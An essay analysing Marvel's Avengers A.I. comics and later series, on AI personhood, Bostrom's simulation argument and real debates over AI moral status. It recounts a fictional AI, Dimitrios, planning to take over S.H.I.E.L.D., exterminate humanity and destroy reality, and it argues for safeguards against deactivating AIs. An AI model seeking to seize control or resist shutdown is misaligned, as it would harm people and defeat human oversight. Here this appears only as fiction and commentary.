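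Jocasta rejects the idea that destroying an AI is less serious than killing a mutant if the AI has a back-up. In a later comic, when Stark tries to restore his erased digital assistant, Friday, from a back-up, she argues that the original Friday would still be dead. A court also treats the Doombot as separate from Doctor Doom when a prosecutor charges him with all of Doom's crimes. Comic Vine recounts that his lawyers call him "as much Doom as Teddy Ruxpin is a grizzly bear", referring to a talking toy, and the judge drops every charge except jaywalking. If copies are separate people, a back-up doesn't make it acceptable to destroy the original.

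AIs are also easier to control than mutants. In another later story, Stark's brother Arno installs a code in Jocasta that makes her obey humans, and plans to broadcast it to every robot in the world. Hollywood Entertainment News' *The House of AIdeas* describes a businessman who defends taking a sentient AI apart by saying he owned her parts. The essay still calls attempts to equate prejudice against AIs with racism "unfortunate". One problem with the comparison is that racism rests on falsehoods about people, while some of the fear of AIs in this series rests on things Dimitrios has done, though that doesn't excuse blaming Alexis or Jessie for his actions.

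Mutants don't necessarily see their resemblance to AIs. Rogue helps the Avengers in the Diamond, but Screen Rant describes a later comic in which the X-Men destroy a group of AIs to protect themselves. After decades of running from Sentinels, mutants have more reason than most people to fear robots.

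## How the ending answers the dispute

Chang saves humanity by refusing to let S.H.I.E.L.D. shut down one android. The last three issues of *Avengers A.I.* also contain a war across the galaxy and an attempt to destroy the universe, but the outcome depends on that decision.

### Issues #10 to #12

In #10, Pym and his party are in the Diamond to delete the riot app, while Chang and Jocasta hunt unregistered AIs outside. The advance publicity in Marvel's *Avengers a.I. (2013) #10 (Tong Variant)* (2014) imitates official alerts. One warns the "citizens" of the Diamond about the Avengers, a "rebel element", and another tells everybody to hail Dimitrios "OR ELSE". This is advertising, but it suggests that Dimitrios has become the ruler of the AIs he promised to free.

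Alexis returns to the Diamond too. According to World of Black Heroes, messages from her future self had already helped her break the encryption on her memory. Dimitrios is so sure he will win that he lets Eton, another of the First Six, restore more of her memories and abilities. This is a bad mistake, because Alexis can now see ten thousand years ahead.

In the future she sees, Dimitrios takes over S.H.I.E.L.D., wipes out humanity and then conquers the universe. By the year 12,000, only the AI Avengers are left to fight him. Humphries told CBR News before the storyline began, in the interview that Uproxx ran, that artificial intelligences "never die", which explains how the team can still be around.

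Dimitrios now wants to destroy the universe, not just get rid of humans, and is trying to do so from the "Golden Knot", the nexus of reality. According to a blog post about the finale, *Avengers A.I. #12* (2014), he cuts off the head of Galactus, a giant who eats planets, and uses the remains to travel to the Creator, a parrot with a bald head. Plot summaries describe Galactus's carcass as a makeshift spaceship. The sales copy in Marvel's *Avengers A.I. (Trade Paperback)* (2014) also mentions a "Galactus Bomb", which may be the same thing.

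Chang stops all this from happening in the present by saving the infected Life Model Decoy, Jessie Clatterbuck. According to Marvel's official biography of Chang, S.H.I.E.L.D. has connected Jessie to its mainframe to deactivate her. Chang has a vision of an imam, which may be a message from God or the result of stress and fatigue, and then disconnects Jessie at the risk of treason charges. Other summaries of the scene are much less clear, and some make it sound as if Chang kills Jessie.

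She also saves everyone else. Jessie's deactivation would have released Dimitrios's malware into the mainframe and given him all of S.H.I.E.L.D.'s resources, which he uses in Alexis's future to exterminate humanity. Without those resources, he can't start the chain of events that leads to the Golden Knot.

Alexis has learned about the malware from her future self and told the Avengers, who fight Dimitrios in the Diamond. But World of Black Heroes describes Chang's help as "unwitting", so she apparently never heard the warning. If that's right, she disobeyed because she thought Jessie shouldn't die, not to protect the mainframe.

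Dimitrios survives. The fight and the failure of his plan weaken him, and he flees the Diamond. Chang hands Jessie over to Pym, who removes the malware and sends her mind to live in the Diamond. The Avengers vow to respect all life, artificial and organic, and leave the Diamond in peace. Alexis, who now calls herself the protector of all life on Earth, stays with the team.

The time travel leaves it unclear whether the future of 12,000 AD still exists. World of Black Heroes gives that future its own number, Reality-14161, and Marvel uses such numbers for alternate timelines. The Avengers may therefore have steered their own world away from that future without undoing it for the people in it. *Age of Ultron*, the series that led into this one, stressed the dangers of changing history, but here a message from the future seems to do no harm.

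Comic Book Wire's reviewer thought the final two chapters were the best part of the second paperback, but called the volume "a mostly mediocre end to a mostly mediocre series". The reviewer found the battle tense because the heroes could plausibly lose, and liked how the chapters explore the way creating AI changes our perception of reality. The reviewer's main complaint about the ending, apart from the wasted First Six, was that Alexis had been overhyped and ended up as "the delivery vessel for a message".

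The ending can fairly be criticized because the series builds Alexis up from the first issue, but Chang, a S.H.I.E.L.D. official who cannot see the future, makes the difference. The criticism is stronger if Chang never got the message. The ending works better for Chang, who has spent the series arguing with her agency about AIs and losing, and this time acts without waiting for permission.

### The Golden Knot and the simulation argument

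Humphries had named the simulation argument as one of the ideas of Bostrom's that influenced the comic. The argument starts from the assumption that a computer could support a conscious mind. A civilization with enough computing power could then run detailed simulations of its own past, full of people who don't know they are in one. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is very likely true:

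- Nearly all civilizations at our level die out before they can run such simulations.
- Nearly all civilizations that could run them choose not to.
- We are living in a simulation.

Let f be the share of civilizations at our level that survive long enough, g the share of those survivors that run simulations of their past, and N the average number of simulations each of them runs. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the share of all such people who are simulated is fgN / (fgN + 1). Suppose that only one civilization in a thousand survives and only one survivor in a thousand runs simulations, but each of those runs a billion. Then fgN is 1,000, and about 99.9% of people with lives like ours are in a simulation. To avoid that result, f or g must be extremely small, and these are the other two possibilities.

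Bostrom discusses the possibilities one by one in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Nick Bostrom*. The argument alone doesn't establish which of them is true.

The Golden Knot can be read as a version of this. Dimitrios comes from a world that runs on somebody else's hardware. He has already left it for ours, and in the finale he tries to leave ours too and confront whoever made it. Comic Book Wire's remark about our perception of reality also fits. People who have made conscious minds inside a computer have a reason to wonder whether they were made the same way.

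Still, this is an interpretation. In the CBR News interview about the storyline, Humphries talked about extinction and the distant future, and mentioned neither Bostrom nor simulations. Bostrom's argument doesn't imply that a simulated person could travel to the edge of the simulation and meet the programmer. Superhero comics also had many cosmic creators before this one. In a *Fantastic Four* story from 2004, Mark Waid, who advised Humphries on *Avengers A.I.*, had his heroes meet a God who looks like the artist Jack Kirby and draws their world with a pencil. The parrot could just as well be a similar joke.

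The blog post about #12 interprets Dimitrios's quest differently, as a disastrous attempt to escape from having a body, and connects him with the comics writer Alan Moore's prediction that advances in computing will soon make society "turn into steam". That interpretation suits an AI who was born without a body, although Dimitrios spends much of the series in a suit of armor. The simulation reading explains more of the plot, since it accounts for the Creator as well as the journey.

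### Are the AIs persons?

The Avengers and S.H.I.E.L.D. disagree first of all about what an AI is. The agency sees Jessie as compromised equipment, while Chang sees her as a living being, and the story firmly supports Chang's view.

The ending doesn't give S.H.I.E.L.D. much of an argument to answer. Chang's respect for AIs comes from her faith, and a vision finally persuades her. Readers have already spent eleven issues with machines who grieve, joke and change their minds, so they don't need convincing. But an official in that world who hadn't met these machines might reasonably ask for more than a colleague's vision.

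The wording of the vow is also slightly wrong. People respect many forms of life, including trees, without thinking that a tree may decide where it lives or must answer for what it does, as a person can. The difference matters in Jessie's case. Pym cures her and sends her to the Diamond, which is much better than deactivation, but the summaries don't mention anyone asking whether she wanted to go. If she had no choice, the Avengers deported her after saving her life.

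The Doombot's later trial for Doctor Doom's crimes comes closer to treating an AI as a person. According to Comic Vine, Victor gets She-Hulk, a superhero and lawyer, to defend the Doombot. Victor thinks the Doombot will have a reason to be better than Doom if a court recognizes him as someone else. The court clears the Doombot of Doom's crimes but holds him responsible for his own jaywalking. The offense is minor, but the vow does not hold an AI responsible for its own acts in this way.

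In the real world, people were still arguing in late 2026 about whether AIs have moral status. Business Standard, in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026), reported that the AI company Anthropic had banned "sustained and needless" cruelty towards its models while remaining highly uncertain whether they have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, objected that training models to believe their welfare matters will make them very hard to control, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (December 2026). Catholic World News, in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations* (October 2026), reported Pope Leo XIV's warning that legal personhood for AI could obscure human responsibility. Both objections would make some sense in the comic, since Dimitrios is hard to control and treating him as a person shouldn't excuse Pym for the virus. But Humphries could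 decide that his AIs were sentient, which nobody can do for real ones.

### Is mistreatment to blame, or Dimitrios?

If AIs turn on humans because humans mistreat them, better treatment should bring peace, but if Dimitrios is the cause, the Avengers only have to beat him. In the ending, they beat him and treat AIs better at the same time, so it's hard to tell which one worked.

Mistreatment does not easily explain Dimitrios himself. Alexis came from the same virus and woke up in the same world, yet she protects humans. By #12 he wants to destroy all of reality, including the Diamond. No grievance against S.H.I.E.L.D. could justify that, and an AI who had joined his revolt to protect the Diamond would have good reason to desert him.

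Many of the other AIs resent humans for mistreating machines, but Comic Vine's page about Chang describes the war as Dimitrios's own obsession, which seems about right. He can recruit AIs who want revenge or protection because humans have given them cause, but most of them might have settled for being left alone.

His plan against S.H.I.E.L.D. also depends on humans behaving badly. He hides the malware in an AI who means no harm and counts on the agency to kill her. In Alexis's future, the agency kills her and humanity dies out. Dimitrios and Hill, S.H.I.E.L.D.'s director, are both willing to sacrifice Jessie for their own ends.

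The plot therefore rewards kindness, but Humphries has arranged things rather conveniently. S.H.I.E.L.D. could have stopped the malware without kindness by keeping Jessie away from the mainframe. If Dimitrios had set the malware to go off when someone rescued her, Chang's decency would have ended the world. The scene is a good argument against killing an AI in a hurry but a weaker one against controlling AIs, especially since Pym has to examine Jessie's mind and remove part of what he finds before she is safe. S.H.I.E.L.D. was right that somebody should check her, but it should have done so as a doctor would, for her sake as well as everyone else's.

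### Can a vow keep the peace?

The vow binds only the Avengers who make it, and they have mostly been on the AIs' side already. The danger to the Diamond came from S.H.I.E.L.D. and the public. Summaries of the ending don't mention Hill disbanding the Robot Hunter Squad or any law against destroying an AI. They also don't mention a promise from the Diamond's inhabitants, although any peace would depend on them too.

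Suppose another AI attacks a bank a year later. The public demands a response, and S.H.I.E.L.D. wants to search the Diamond for the culprit. The vow doesn't specify who may search, what evidence they need, or who judges the accused AI. The Avengers could block S.H.I.E.L.D. by force, but then the AIs' safety depends on which superheroes are on duty. Dimitrios is also still at large, so another attack may come sooner.

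Law would help with much of this, but in the series it is mostly a threat to AIs. S.H.I.E.L.D. condemns Jessie through its official procedures, and Chang risks a charge of treason by saving her. If everyone had followed the rules, humanity would have died out. A vow helps in that situation because it can make people like Chang more willing to disobey a bad order.

But it can't protect them afterwards or put someone like Chang in every holding cell. The AIs would be better off with a few guarantees: a hearing before any deactivation, someone to speak for the accused, and a ban on attacking the Diamond's hardware. Humans would need something in return, such as a way to have the Diamond hand over or stop an AI who attacks them. None of this would make a dramatic final page, and the series had little room for it in twelve issues.

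### What later comics did with the settlement

*Avengers: Ultron Forever* (2015) is the closest thing to a sequel. Comic Book Wire notes that it continues a few of the subplots but not the main story. It is mostly useful for following the Doombot, whose friendship with the Vision holds up better there than Pym's precautions. It doesn't show whether the peace between humans and the Diamond would last.

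In *The Vision*, a twelve-issue series that Tom King began later that year with the artist Gabriel Hernandez Walta, the test is more ordinary. The Vision builds himself a wife and two children and moves with them to a suburb of Washington. Their life there goes horribly wrong, even though no army of robots threatens the neighbors and no Robot Hunter Squad comes to the door.

Aarhus University's *Artificial Life in the Suburbs* describes how the children have trouble at school while their parents find suburban life more and more meaningless. The narrator reveals in the first issue that one of the family will set fire to two neighbors' house, killing them. The Visions see very little in human habits, so being left in peace isn't enough for them. They want to belong among people they can't understand, and a promise to respect all life doesn't help them do that.

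The worst violence is within the Vision's own family. As Kotaku Australia recounts, Victor Mancha kills the Vision's son, Vin, and the Vision's wife, Virginia, kills Victor in return. She does it to keep her husband from murdering Victor, his own brother, because that murder might have led him to justify killing anyone who threatened his family. Then she confesses to the police and takes her own life. Virginia, also a machine, has killed the same Victor whom Pym had mourned and found again in the Diamond, though Victor returns in later comics. In the last scene, the Vision is secretly building a replacement for one of the dead.

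These deaths don't exactly break the Avengers' vow, which was supposed to settle the dispute between humans and AIs. But they make the vow look naive about the AIs, who can wrong each other as badly as humans have wronged them. Virginia at least confesses to the ordinary police, as a human killer might, so her neighbors' institutions have some way of dealing with her.

*Iron Man 2020*, which Marvel published six years after *Avengers A.I.* ended, is much harder to reconcile with a lasting settlement. In it, a group of robots called the A.I. Army fights for equal rights. If the vow had become law, the robots would already have had at least some of those rights, and Arno Stark's plan to broadcast his obedience code would have been a crime against millions of people.
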